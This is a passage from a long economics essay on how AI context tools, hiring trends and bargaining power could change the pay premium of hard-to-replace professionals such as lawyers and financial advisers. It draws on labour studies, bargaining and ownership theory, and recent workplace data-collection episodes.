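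A law firm could measure δ directly by randomly dividing comparable cases into three groups. The original lawyer would finish the cases in the first group, a colleague with the ordinary files would take over the second, and a colleague with a context tool would take over the third. Suppose that, working to the same standard, the original lawyer needs another 20 hours to finish a case, the colleague with the files needs 30, and the colleague with the tool needs 24. The colleague then produces a third less per hour than the original lawyer when using the files and a sixth less when using the tool, so the tool reduces δ from 33% to 17%.

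In the earlier example of the half-time worker, pay began to change only once δ fell below 25%, so a drop of that size would matter if handoffs affected all of her work equally. The programming experiment compares only successors who had the record with successors who did not, and these correspond to the two groups of colleagues.

Researchers would also have to tell clients about the switch and ask whether they would hire the firm again. Measuring hours alone would miss a client who gets equally good work from the colleague but still wants his original lawyer back.

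## Hours and pay since generative AI spread

An experiment of that kind would measure the handoff cost at one law firm, while pay statistics cover whole occupations. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used AI chatbot, in November 2022, which gives a convenient date for comparing pay before and after. If AI has begun to make professionals easier to replace, their pay should have started to change since then.

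### What a smaller premium would look like

If AI were reducing the pay premium for being hard to replace, the clearest sign would be an hours elasticity of earnings that fell towards 1 in occupations such as corporate law. The part-time penalty would shrink. Pay would also rise less steeply with experience, since lawyers start to earn the premium only some years into their careers.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate of how the elasticity or the part-time penalty has changed in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists have instead studied average hours, average pay and hiring, which are only loosely connected to the premium.

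Even a large improvement in handoffs would be hard to detect in a survey. If the half-time lawyer got back the $4,200 a year that handoffs may cost her, the elasticity would fall from 1.34 to about 1.19. Denning and colleagues got estimates just as far apart by correcting for misreported hours in two different ways. Wage data are also scarce. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the Current Population Survey, but only part of its sample answers the wage questions, so their pay results were noisier than their hours results.

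Pay can also rise less steeply with experience for reasons unrelated to handoffs. If firms hire fewer beginners and choose only the strongest, average starting pay goes up.

Most studies rank occupations by their *AI exposure*, a score for how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Dominski and Lee asked two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what percentage of each task in an official list AI could perform at successive stages of its development. Customer service representatives scored about 50% for the first chatbots and over 80% for later models. Helpline callers rarely care who answers, so these workers had little irreplaceability premium to lose. Exposure scores mostly reflect AI doing the work, which changes k in Goldin's equation, so they are a poor guide to whether a colleague could take over a client.

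### Longer weeks in diaries, shorter weeks in surveys

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether working time grew more in occupations with higher exposure to generative AI. They compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, using diaries from the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps.

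The change in weekly working time was 3.75 hours higher in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, and the change in leisure was 3.85 hours lower. The average American's working week did not grow by 3.75 hours. In a February 2025 draft, Jiang and colleagues put the difference in working time at 3.15 hours.

The estimate looks too large to be the effect of AI alone. It is more than a tenth of the sample's average working week of 35.2 hours. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 33% of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. If only a third of workers changed their hours, each would have had to add about 11 hours a week to produce it. Each diary also covers a single day, and the survey samples different people every year, so it has no data on the same person before and after ChatGPT.

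The rise in hours with AI exposure also doesn't seem to extend to greedy jobs. Jiang and colleagues separated out occupations that averaged at least 45 hours a week in 2021, which covered about 12% of respondents, and found that hours did not rise with exposure in that group. The group probably includes law and senior management. People who already worked 60 hours may have had no more time to give, so the result doesn't show that their jobs became less demanding.

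In a second analysis, Jiang and colleagues measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely AI patents matched its tasks from 2004 to 2023. Hours again rose with exposure, and women's rose more than men's. Because women typically work fewer hours, this narrowed the gap in hours. It would also narrow the annual pay gap, even if the hours elasticity did not change.

Dominski and Lee found the opposite for hours when they compared the six months from October 2022 with the six months from October 2024. Occupations in which AI's capabilities had grown most had shorter hours in people's main jobs, lower employment and higher unemployment. Full-time work also fell among some groups of workers, and fell more in occupations that depend on complex reasoning.

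In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo found that workers highly exposed to AI had longer hours and faster wage growth than other workers before large language models arrived, and that both gaps shrank markedly afterwards. This result falls between the other two.

The time periods could explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues' comparison stops in 2023, when AI was mostly helping people do more, while the other two studies continue into years when employers were hiring fewer people in exposed jobs. They also left out the technology sector, which had large layoffs in 2024 and 2025. The studies also measure hours differently. A diary can record twenty minutes of work after dinner that the same person might leave out when a survey asks how many hours they worked.

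### No change in Danish pay records

Denmark has better data because researchers there can link workers' survey answers about AI to official pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations and followed their monthly records to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release.

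Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT. Adopting chatbots changed neither their earnings nor their hours, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots daily and those who saved more than an hour a day. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, based on the same kind of data, found no change in occupations with flexible pay either, so rigid wage agreements are an unlikely explanation.

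The one clear change was that workers who adopted chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so chatbots may explain little of the faster growth.

Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates are precise, but their main comparison, between people who use AI and people who don't, could miss a fall in the irreplaceability premium. A lawyer becomes easier to replace when her colleagues have a tool that knows her client, whether or not she uses it herself. If users and non-users had become equally replaceable, the comparison would find no difference. The comparison of workplaces is more useful here, and it also found no effect on pay or hours. But the records end in 2024, and most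 of the tools in the survey were chatbots for drafting and analysis.

### What people do with the time they save

In Denmark, 85% of AI users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and far fewer took it as leisure. Ahn and Carollo similarly found in American data that highly exposed workers became more likely to change activities while staying in the same job.

A field study by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, describes how this happened at an American technology company with 200 employees and broad access to generative AI. Ye observed work there over eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Counts, in an interview for the university's business school, that work had intensified in three ways. People took on tasks that others would once have done. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings or in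 the evening, when they used to take breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, some with AI agents running in the background.

Managers often had not asked for this. Employees enjoyed the momentum at first but later described feeling busier and less able to switch off. Ye fears a cycle in which extra output becomes the new standard. The study covers one technology company, has no comparison group and did not measure hours, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

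Under the first form of intensification, a designer who can write code can do some of a programmer's work but still doesn't know what the programmer promised a client last month, so the two aren't fully interchangeable. The second form makes a job greedier, because a person who sends prompts at 10 p.m. is working the hours that Goldin's clients pay extra for, but isn't paid extra.

The Danish and Californian evidence better supports the idea that work expands to fill the time AI saves than the idea that the long-hours premium has survived and people are working more to earn it. If people were working more for the premium, hours should have grown most where pay rises most steeply with hours, but Jiang and colleagues found no growth in the occupations with the longest weeks. If work is expanding to fill the saved time, hours can rise whether the premium grows, shrinks or stays the same.

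It may also be too early to see an effect. Most of the evidence on hours comes from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could maintain a client's file or search ten years of emails. Even firms that now have good context tools might show no effect on pay until handing off work becomes much easier.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The evidence of change is stronger for hiring than for pay. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. The first group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the second, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

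Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. In Denmark, young people also lost ground in exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the firms adopting generative AI were not responsible for the decline. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a Brookings review, calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

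Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They identified the firms that had adopted generative AI by looking for job advertisements seeking people to integrate it. According to Ahn and Carollo, they too found that early-career workers lost out. Ahn and Carollo also find weaker hiring and no unusual rise in job losses in their own data, though they see recent signs of recovery.

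The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, calculates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the whole economy it had hardly changed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap. The estimate also assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old pace for another seven years.

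Weaker hiring of beginners could make senior professionals harder to replace, because a firm with fewer associates has fewer people who know a case well enough to step in. The experienced lawyers who might take over a client in ten years will be the people firms are hiring now. Context tools would have to make up for that loss before they lowered the pay premium.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost employment in occupations that rely on *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained it in occupations that rely on *tacit* knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. A partner's sense of which director really makes the decisions is tacit knowledge. Demand for people with such knowledge therefore seems to have held up, although the study did not separate knowledge of a particular client from general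 experience.

The same study found little change in base pay so far. This is the closest thing to a test of whether pay now rises less steeply with experience, but it leaves out bonuses and equity, through which bankers and law partners earn much of their premium. An analysis by the investment firm Apollo did find an effect, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*. Wages in highly exposed occupations grew 6.7% more slowly after 2023 than in occupations with low exposure. The gap was 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and absent among the highest-paid, which include the greedy jobs.

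### Why careful work could become dearer

A shrinking premium could also come from worse jobs. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model a firm that can see a worker's results but not how careful he is. They assume that AI makes both careful and merely acceptable work easier but saves more effort on acceptable work, because a chatbot can produce a passable draft in seconds but checking every clause still takes hours.

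Suppose a careful worker always produces $200,000 for the firm, while one who does acceptable work produces it 60% of the time and otherwise nothing. The firm can pay a bonus for success but can't fine him for failure. He would want $60,000 to make up for the effort of careful work and $20,000 for acceptable work. He will take the job only if it leaves him at least $30,000 ahead after counting his effort, because his outside option is worth that much.

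Care raises a worker's chance of success by 40 percentage points and costs him an extra $40,000 of effort, so he will only be careful if he is paid at least $40,000 ÷ 0.4, or $100,000, for success. If AI cuts the effort of careful work to $55,000 and of acceptable work to $5,000, the extra effort grows to $50,000 and the pay needed to motivate care rises to $125,000.

| Job the firm could offer | Worker's pay | Firm's profit | Worker's pay minus cost of effort |
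|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, before AI | $100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Acceptable work, before AI | $50,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Careful work, after AI | $125,000 | $75,000 | $70,000 |
| Acceptable work, after AI | $35,000 | $85,000 | $30,000 |

Before AI, the firm makes more from careful work, so it pays $100,000. With AI, it makes more from acceptable work, so it offers $35,000. The worker is worse off by $10,000 and the firm by $15,000, although AI has made every kind of work easier. The firm can't avoid this by asking its staff not to use AI, because each worker would still save effort by using it.

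Fahn and colleagues distinguish "good" jobs, which involve discretion, judgement and responsibility for quality, from "bad" jobs, which are narrower and more standardised. They also argue that the change can reinforce itself. If good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, which worsens workers' outside options and makes bad jobs even cheaper to fill.

A standardised job should also be easier to hand to a colleague. If law firms redesigned associates' work in this way, a fall in full-time pay would probably shrink the part-time penalty. But the model also allows the pay gap between careful and routine jobs to widen, because a firm that still needs careful work after AI arrives has to pay $125,000 for it.

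The argument depends on which kind of work AI makes easier. If AI cut the effort of careful work to $30,000 and of acceptable work to $5,000, the firm would need to pay only $62,500 to motivate care and would keep the good job. Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on studies such as the customer support trial, in which weaker workers gained most, but that trial used a much older model. Epoch AI's newer test, from November, gives them some support. Even the leading models did not reach the standard Epoch expects of employees, so reaching it still takes human effort. That could change as AI gets better at checking its own work. Nobody has yet tested whether firms are redesigning jobs for this reason.

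### Separating AI from remote work

The move to remote work began in 2020 and affected many of the same office jobs as AI, so it could account for changes that look like effects of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work and still found the gap in young people's employment. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of 2022 with 2023 removes fixed differences between occupations, but not the effect of a change in those years, such as a return to the office, that mainly affected jobs people can do at home.

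Remote work can also lengthen hours when employers combine it with AI. Jiang and colleagues compared remote-capable occupations with more and less exposure to AI tools for monitoring staff. After the pandemic began, hours grew more in the more exposed occupations, especially those exposed to tools that direct and evaluate workers.

Remote work might reduce the pay penalty for mothers without making anyone easier to replace. A lawyer who can take an 11 p.m. client call at home may be able to keep a greedy job that she would otherwise have left when her child was born. Her pay would rise relative to a father's, but the client would still need to reach her in particular. A smaller pay gap between mothers and fathers in the 2020s would therefore not be evidence that colleagues can hand off clients more easily.

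The model of the price of flexibility can help separate the effect of context tools from that of working from home. In the earlier invented market, context tools cut the premium for inflexible hours from $20,000 to $13,300 and raised the share of flexible jobs from half to two-thirds. If firms' costs instead stay the same and working from home halves the extra pay each worker needs to accept inflexible hours, the premium also falls to $13,300. But fewer people then want flexible jobs, and their share drops to one-third.

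Researchers would need to track the premium and the share of flexible jobs together. Dominski and Lee found a decline in full-time work in some groups, but unemployment rose in the same occupations. Some of those people may have worked part-time because they couldn't find a full-time job, rather than because of context tools.

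## Who gains when the employer holds the context

Even if researchers found that the pay premium had shrunk, they could not use Goldin's model to work out who had kept the money, because it assumes that competition makes pay equal to output. Finding out who gains from a context tool requires a model in which worker and employer bargain over what each would lose if they parted.

### Splitting what the firm would lose

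Suppose a client account brings a law firm $1,000 a year after ordinary salaries and other costs. If the lawyer who runs it left, the firm would lose 60% of that income, because her colleagues don't know the client's history and the client is attached to her. The firm would therefore pay up to $600 a year on top of her ordinary salary to keep her. If she could earn only an ordinary salary elsewhere and she and the firm split the $600 evenly, she gets a premium of $300 and the firm keeps $700.

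The firm now buys a context tool, so if she left, a well-briefed colleague could take over and only 20% of the income would go with her. Half of the threatened loss is now $100, and her pay falls by $200, even though she does the same work for the same client and the handoff may never happen. In Goldin's equation, by contrast, the full-time lawyer kept her $200,000 after the tool arrived because her output had not changed.

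The tool might instead leave clients as attached as before but save so much time that one lawyer can run three accounts. If 60% of each would still leave with her, the firm stands to lose $1,800, and her premium is $900. For a firm with three such accounts, the possibilities are:

| | Premiums paid to the three lawyers | What the firm keeps of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | $300, $300 and $300 | $2,100 |
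| Tool, and most clients would stay with the firm | $100, $100 and $100 | $2,700 |
| Tool, and one star serves every client | $900, $0 and $0 | $2,100 |

In the last case, the star gains exactly what her two colleagues lose. The firm also saves two ordinary salaries, but it now depends on one person for $1,800 a year.

A tool can close the gap in premium between full-time and part-time workers without raising anybody's pay. Suppose a part-time lawyer shares an account the size of a full-timer's with a colleague, so that only 20% of its income would leave with her and her premium is $100. Before the tool, the full-timer's premium is $300. Afterwards both get $100, and the firm keeps the $200 that the full-timer loses.

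The lawyer's outside option can raise all these figures. If a rival firm would pay her an extra $300 a year for the clients she brought along, she won't stay for a smaller premium. Keeping her is worth $600 to her firm, so they split the remaining $300 evenly and her premium is $450. Lawyers are well placed to threaten to leave because their professional rules forbid most non-compete agreements. The context tool also weakens this threat, since fewer clients would follow her and the rival would offer less.

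### Why a firm would pay for a spare lawyer

The example had only one lawyer who knew the client. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) analyzes how a firm bargains with several workers when neither side can commit to a wage, so either can reopen the deal at any time.

Suppose two lawyers both know the $1,000 account, and either could run it alone. Each still gets a premium, even though the firm would lose no income if one left, because it would then depend on the other, who could demand $300. That would leave the firm with $700. With both lawyers, it keeps $1,000 less two premiums. If each premium is w, the firm gains $1,000 − 2w − $700 when the first lawyer stays, and she gains w. An even split makes these gains equal, so w is $100.

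The firm pays $200 in total premiums instead of $300, although the second lawyer's knowledge adds nothing to the firm's income. With three such lawyers, each gets $50, and with ten, each gets about $5.50. In a pharmacy chain, everyone on the rota can read the same record, so by the same reasoning each person's premium is close to zero.

The theory also explains why someone's departure can raise the pay of those who stay. In the example, the remaining lawyer's premium triples. Wolinsky (1996), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts*, makes the same point in a model with repeated renegotiation, where a worker who quits weakens the firm's bargaining position with the remaining staff. The raises German workers received after a colleague died suddenly fit this pattern, though hard-to-replace skills could produce such raises in other ways.

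Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, conclude that this bargaining distorts the owner's decisions about technology and organisation. In the first example, the firm would pay up to $200 a year for a context tool that never helped anyone take over a case, just because it lowers the lawyer's premium. Spending on context tools would then be weak evidence that handoffs had improved.

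Each lawyer would also get $100 under the *Shapley value*, a standard rule for dividing joint income that averages what each person adds over all the orders in which the group could form. The firm and two lawyers can form in six orders. A given lawyer adds $600 in only one of them, when she joins after the firm and before her colleague, so her average is $100. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found that the original bargaining game does not quite produce this division, but that a slightly different game does. In both games, a context tool that lets one more person take over weakens the bargaining position of everybody who already could.

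### Who should own what a worker learns

Bargaining also affects how much people bother to learn. Oliver Hart and John Moore, building on Hart's earlier work with Sanford Grossman, argued that contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so ownership matters most when people disagree. Whoever owns an asset can keep using it if the parties separate, which gives the owner a better outside option and therefore a larger share of the gains. A law firm can own its office, brand and files, but not what its lawyers know.

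*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this theory to AI. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning her customers' tastes, and no contract can specify that effort. In the simplest version, a manager whose knowledge is worth an extra $100 gets the full $100 if she owns the café, because she could use the knowledge without headquarters. If headquarters owns the café, she gets only $50. As long as the knowledge can't be transferred to anyone else, joint income is higher when she owns the café.

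AI changes the result by turning what the manager knows into something headquarters can hold. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge that makes it valuable, and it gains from coordinating the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use λ for the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort (Goldin uses the letter differently) and α for the share of that value she could achieve alone. Central ownership is certainly better if λ is more than 1 + 3α. If a manager could achieve only a fifth of the value alone, headquarters should take control once coordination raises the value by more than 60%. If she could achieve all of it alone, the threshold rises to four times the value. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds if headquarters' own contribution matters enough.

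Corporate law probably lies between these cases. A partner may be able to handle a dispute alone, while a merger needs tax, competition and employment specialists from the same firm.

Headquarters also needs the capacity to use the context it holds. If there are 100 accounts and headquarters can follow only ten, the sufficient condition for central ownership is met only if coordination multiplies the value of effort about twelvefold, again taking α as 0.2. If AI lets headquarters follow 80, the multiple drops to about 1.5. In a law firm, the management or a star partner with the same tools could play the role of headquarters, and the theory doesn't determine which.

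Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These trends are consistent with the theory, but they began long before generative AI and had many causes. A cookie shop also needs to know much less about each customer than a law firm does.

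When the firm owns the context, people have less reason to learn about clients, because they profit less from what they learn. Suppose the lawyer would want at least $150 a year to make the effort of getting to know a client. She will do it for a premium of $300 but not for $100, and at $100 the tool will have less to record. The firm could pay her directly for learning, but it can't easily see how well she knows the client. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model a broader version of this risk, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). In their model, people who rely on AI agents learn less themselves and so add less to general knowledge, which could gradually disappear.

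In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local managers. A café chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply, while its manual already standardises much of what the local manager does. AI could give the manager the skills of headquarters and let her leave the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which one person with AI did as well as a pair without it.

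If Goldfarb is right, AI improves the lawyer's outside option in the bargaining example. If a general AI model does enough research and drafting for her to serve the client from her own small firm and earn the whole $600 that would follow her, her current firm has to match it, and her premium doubles from $300 to $600. But a context tool gives the firm the client knowledge she used to supply, so whether AI strengthens her or the firm depends on which of them gets more of what the other used to provide.

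### Experts and beginners

How a tool affects pay also depends on which part of the work it takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson are known for arguing that expertise earns more when fewer people have it. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) summarise two possible outcomes. Wages can rise when technology takes over the less expert tasks and demand for specialists expands. They can fall when it makes expert skills available to more people, though more of those people may find work.

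By this reasoning, a tool that drafts standard contracts should raise the pay of a lawyer who keeps the hard negotiations, while a context tool should lower it by giving everyone in the firm knowledge that only she had. Both effects can occur at once. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also report that workers gain more from AI when they already know the project, so drafting tools may make knowing a client more valuable until a context tool spreads that knowledge.

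Another theory, developed by Luis Garicano, treats a firm as a *knowledge hierarchy*. Juniors handle routine problems and pass the difficult ones up to more knowledgeable experts, whose time is scarce. If AI can handle the routine problems by itself, it acts like a large supply of cheap juniors, and each expert can resolve the hard cases for many more of them. Experts gain, while human juniors have to compete with the AI. If AI can only advise a person who does the work, it acts like a cheap expert, and juniors gain because they need to pass fewer problems up.

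The AI assistant in the customer support trial only advised human staff, and the newest workers gained most from it. The agents of 2026 can do much of a junior's work on their own, so the advantage should be moving towards experts. Young workers have lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with that shift, although the cause is uncertain. The prediction is less clear for tools that hold client context, because it relies on a hierarchy model that treats expertise as general skill, and an expert whose advantage is knowing one client gains nothing from an agent that already has the client's file.

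### When financial advisers could take their clients with them

A rule change in finance gave workers more control over their clients. American financial advisers usually work under *non-solicitation agreements*, which let them join a competitor but forbid them to approach former clients, often for a year. A *non-compete agreement* is stricter and forbids working for a competitor.

In August 2004, three large brokerages, Smith Barney, Merrill Lynch and UBS, signed the Protocol for Broker Recruiting, which let advisers who moved between member firms contact the clients they had served without being sued. More than 1,500 firms later joined. Clifford and Gerken (2019), in *Investment in Human Capital and Labor Mobility*, treat this as a transfer of ownership of client relationships from firm to adviser. They compare advisers before and after their firms joined with advisers in the same county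 whose firms had not joined.

After their firms joined, the rate of customer disputes fell by 42%, from about 7 in every 1,000 advisers a year to 4. Advisers became 27% more likely to gain a licence to give investment advice, which is useful at any firm, and 51% less likely to gain a supervisor's licence, which is worth most at the firm where they already work. Those who stayed at one firm throughout changed in the same way, so the results don't come only from firms hiring different people.

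The theory of ownership predicts that an adviser who can take her clients with her has more reason to look after them. If a context tool shifts control towards the firm, the same theory implies that she will put less effort into clients and more into skills that only her current employer values.

But Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021), in *Unlocking clients*, studied the same protocol and found the opposite effect on behaviour, with misconduct rising by about 40% when firms joined. Before joining, large firms were about 23% more likely to fire an adviser after misconduct. That extra risk of being fired disappeared once the adviser could take her clients away. Fees in a small sample of brokerages were 18% higher after three years, so clients may not have benefited from the freedom to follow their advisers either.

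Differing definitions of misconduct don't obviously explain why the two studies disagree, since Clifford and Gerken also found a fall using a broader measure that includes criminal charges and dismissals. Both studies could be right if existing advisers behaved better while the firms hired people with worse records. Clifford and Gerken mainly compare the same adviser over time, while Gurun and colleagues emphasise changes within each branch, which would include the new hires. This explanation is a conjecture, and firms chose when to join, which complicates both studies. The later version of Clifford and Gerken's paper, *Property Rights to Client Relationships and Financial Advisor Incentives* (2021), still reports fewer complaints.

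Reuter (2019), a conference discussion of Gurun and colleagues' work, presents a choice between firms underinvesting in advisers and advisers underinvesting in clients. A firm that owns the client relationship has a reason to train and monitor its staff, while an adviser who owns it has a reason to work hard at it. A context tool would probably make it easier for firms to discipline staff, because they would lose less by firing them. Whether clients gain depends on whether firms or advisers were behaving worse beforehand.

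The protocol is also useful because it separates the client relationship from the recorded context. A departing adviser could take only clients' names, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and account titles. All other records had to stay with the old firm, which had to send on account details within two business days of a client's written request. Gurun and colleagues estimate that advisers still took about 40% of their clients' assets with them, which they call a lower bound. In a 2013 industry survey that Clifford and Gerken cite, advisers said they had moved 71%.

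So in this business, a firm that kept its files still lost at least 40% of the assets. If the same were true of the $1,000 account, a context tool could cut the threatened loss from 60% only to 40%, not to 20%, and the lawyer's premium would fall to $200 instead of $100. The firms of the 2000s had no AI to brief the colleague who called on Monday morning, so a modern tool might help a firm keep more clients. But clients who follow an adviser choose to start again at a firm that has little of their history, so they can't value the file very highly.

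Control over clients affected how firms grew. Gurun and colleagues found that small firms' revenue rose by about 27% when they joined the Broker Protocol, because they could recruit advisers from large firms without paying a settlement. Large firms gained only briefly and lost advisers in the long run. Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and UBS have since left, according to *Broker Protocol*, a guide on a securities-law website. Smith Barney belonged to Citigroup, so two of the three founding firms have withdrawn.

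### Recording what employees know

Employers have begun to collect workers' knowledge directly. In April 2026, Meta told employees in the United States that a programme called the Model Capability Initiative would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. The programme also took occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers and that it used the data for no other purpose.

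Employees could not at first opt out of Meta's mouse-tracking programme. Some feared that it would capture passwords or immigration documents, and others that Meta would use the data to replace them. By June, about 1,500 people had signed a petition, which eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta allowed staff to pause the recording for 30 minutes or ask for an exemption. Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after sensitive data had been left exposed (Stan, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), an engineer had found that people across the company could open the records, including private conversations. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that it would be voluntary if it returned.

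The petition won the pauses and exemptions, but the data leak stopped the programme. Meta's staff were also unusually well placed to object, since many of them could find work elsewhere. Most of what the programme recorded was general skill, such as choosing from a menu, rather than knowledge of a particular client. Those recordings would help Meta build agents that can use a computer, but a colleague could not use them to find out why a contract has an odd clause.

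Chinese companies have gone further towards capturing context. The software colleague.skill, whose popularity had worried young workers, can use messages and files from the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk to write a colleague's weekly reports, run routine processes and review code. In Global Neighbours' *How AI is mining worker data to reshape the labor market*, its creator said he wanted to preserve knowledge, not to replace people.

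Within days, a developer named Deng Xiaoxian responded by releasing an "anti-distillation" tool. An employee whose manager demands a written guide to her work can first run it through the software, which produces a version that looks complete and professional but leaves out the essential knowledge. Deng told Hou that turning one's experience into an AI program amounts to distilling oneself "into a replaceable component". Any context tool that relies on what staff choose to record has this weakness, because the firm can't easily tell a good file from an empty one until somebody needs it.

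There is some experimental evidence that workers hold back data that would help to train AI. Harvard's D3 institute describes an experiment in which half the workers watched a video explaining that their data would be used this way, and the other half watched a similar video that did not mention it. Of those told about AI training, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. They were also less willing to take further surveys at their existing pay. In the accompanying theory, each worker withholds knowledge to protect her future bargaining power. The experiment shows that workers anticipate this problem, but the stakes were small and the data were survey answers, so it does not show how much a lawyer would hide.

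In the bargaining example, if filling in the client file cuts the lawyer's premium from $300 to $100, she loses $200 a year and the firm gains the same amount, so no payment could leave both better off. If the file also saves the firm $50 a year by making her holidays less disruptive, the firm gains $250, and any payment between $200 and $250 a year benefits both. But once the firm has the file, it could stop paying, and she would have nothing left to withhold. She would therefore want the money up front, or a contract that the firm could not reopen. A single employee can rarely get such terms, which is one reason for staff to bargain together over recording client information.

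### What the law lets each side keep

A worker can be hard to replace because they know the client and because the client might follow them to another firm. Law affects both. A context tool helps the firm keep the knowledge, and a non-solicitation clause helps it keep the client. A firm with both might lose almost nothing when someone leaves.

Many American workers have accepted limits of this kind. Gurun and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of employees were bound by non-compete agreements and 38% had signed one at some time, including people who had not finished high school. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning most such agreements in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked it before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Enforcement therefore still depends on state law, which varies widely. California refuses to enforce non-competes, and courts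 in several states are sceptical even of non-solicitation clauses. Clifford and Gerken point out that Californian firms can still discourage people from leaving by suing over trade secrets or deferring part of their pay.

Non-competes can help the people who sign them. Clifford and Gerken cite a study by Lavetti, Simon and White, who found that pay rose faster with time at a practice for doctors who had signed one. A practice is more willing to introduce a new doctor to its patients if it knows she can't take them with her when she leaves. In the same way, a senior partner might share clients more readily with a junior who couldn't take them away.

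Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. It generally doesn't cover the skill and experience a worker builds up on the job. The boundary is unclear when a worker remembers a client's habits but has taken no documents. Recording that knowledge should strengthen the employer's claim to it, even if the worker still remembers all of it. The firm can then point to a particular file, show that it restricted access, and argue that an employee wrote it as part of her job.

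What a departing employee remembers about a client can still help her compete. If the law forbids her to use the old firm's file, she can ask the client to explain its history again, which takes the client's time. A client that keeps its own copy of the file can give it to her immediately.

### Context in the hands of the AI supplier

A firm that moves a client's history from one lawyer's memory into an AI tool may be storing it on another company's servers. The firm then depends on the supplier as it used to depend on the lawyer. Suppose changing suppliers would lose the firm 30% of the $1,000 account, because years of summaries and links don't transfer to the new system. If the firm and the supplier split that $300 evenly, the supplier gets $150 a year. The lawyer now gets $100, the supplier $150 and the firm $750. The lawyer gets $200 less than before the tool arrived, and three-quarters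 of that has gone to the supplier.

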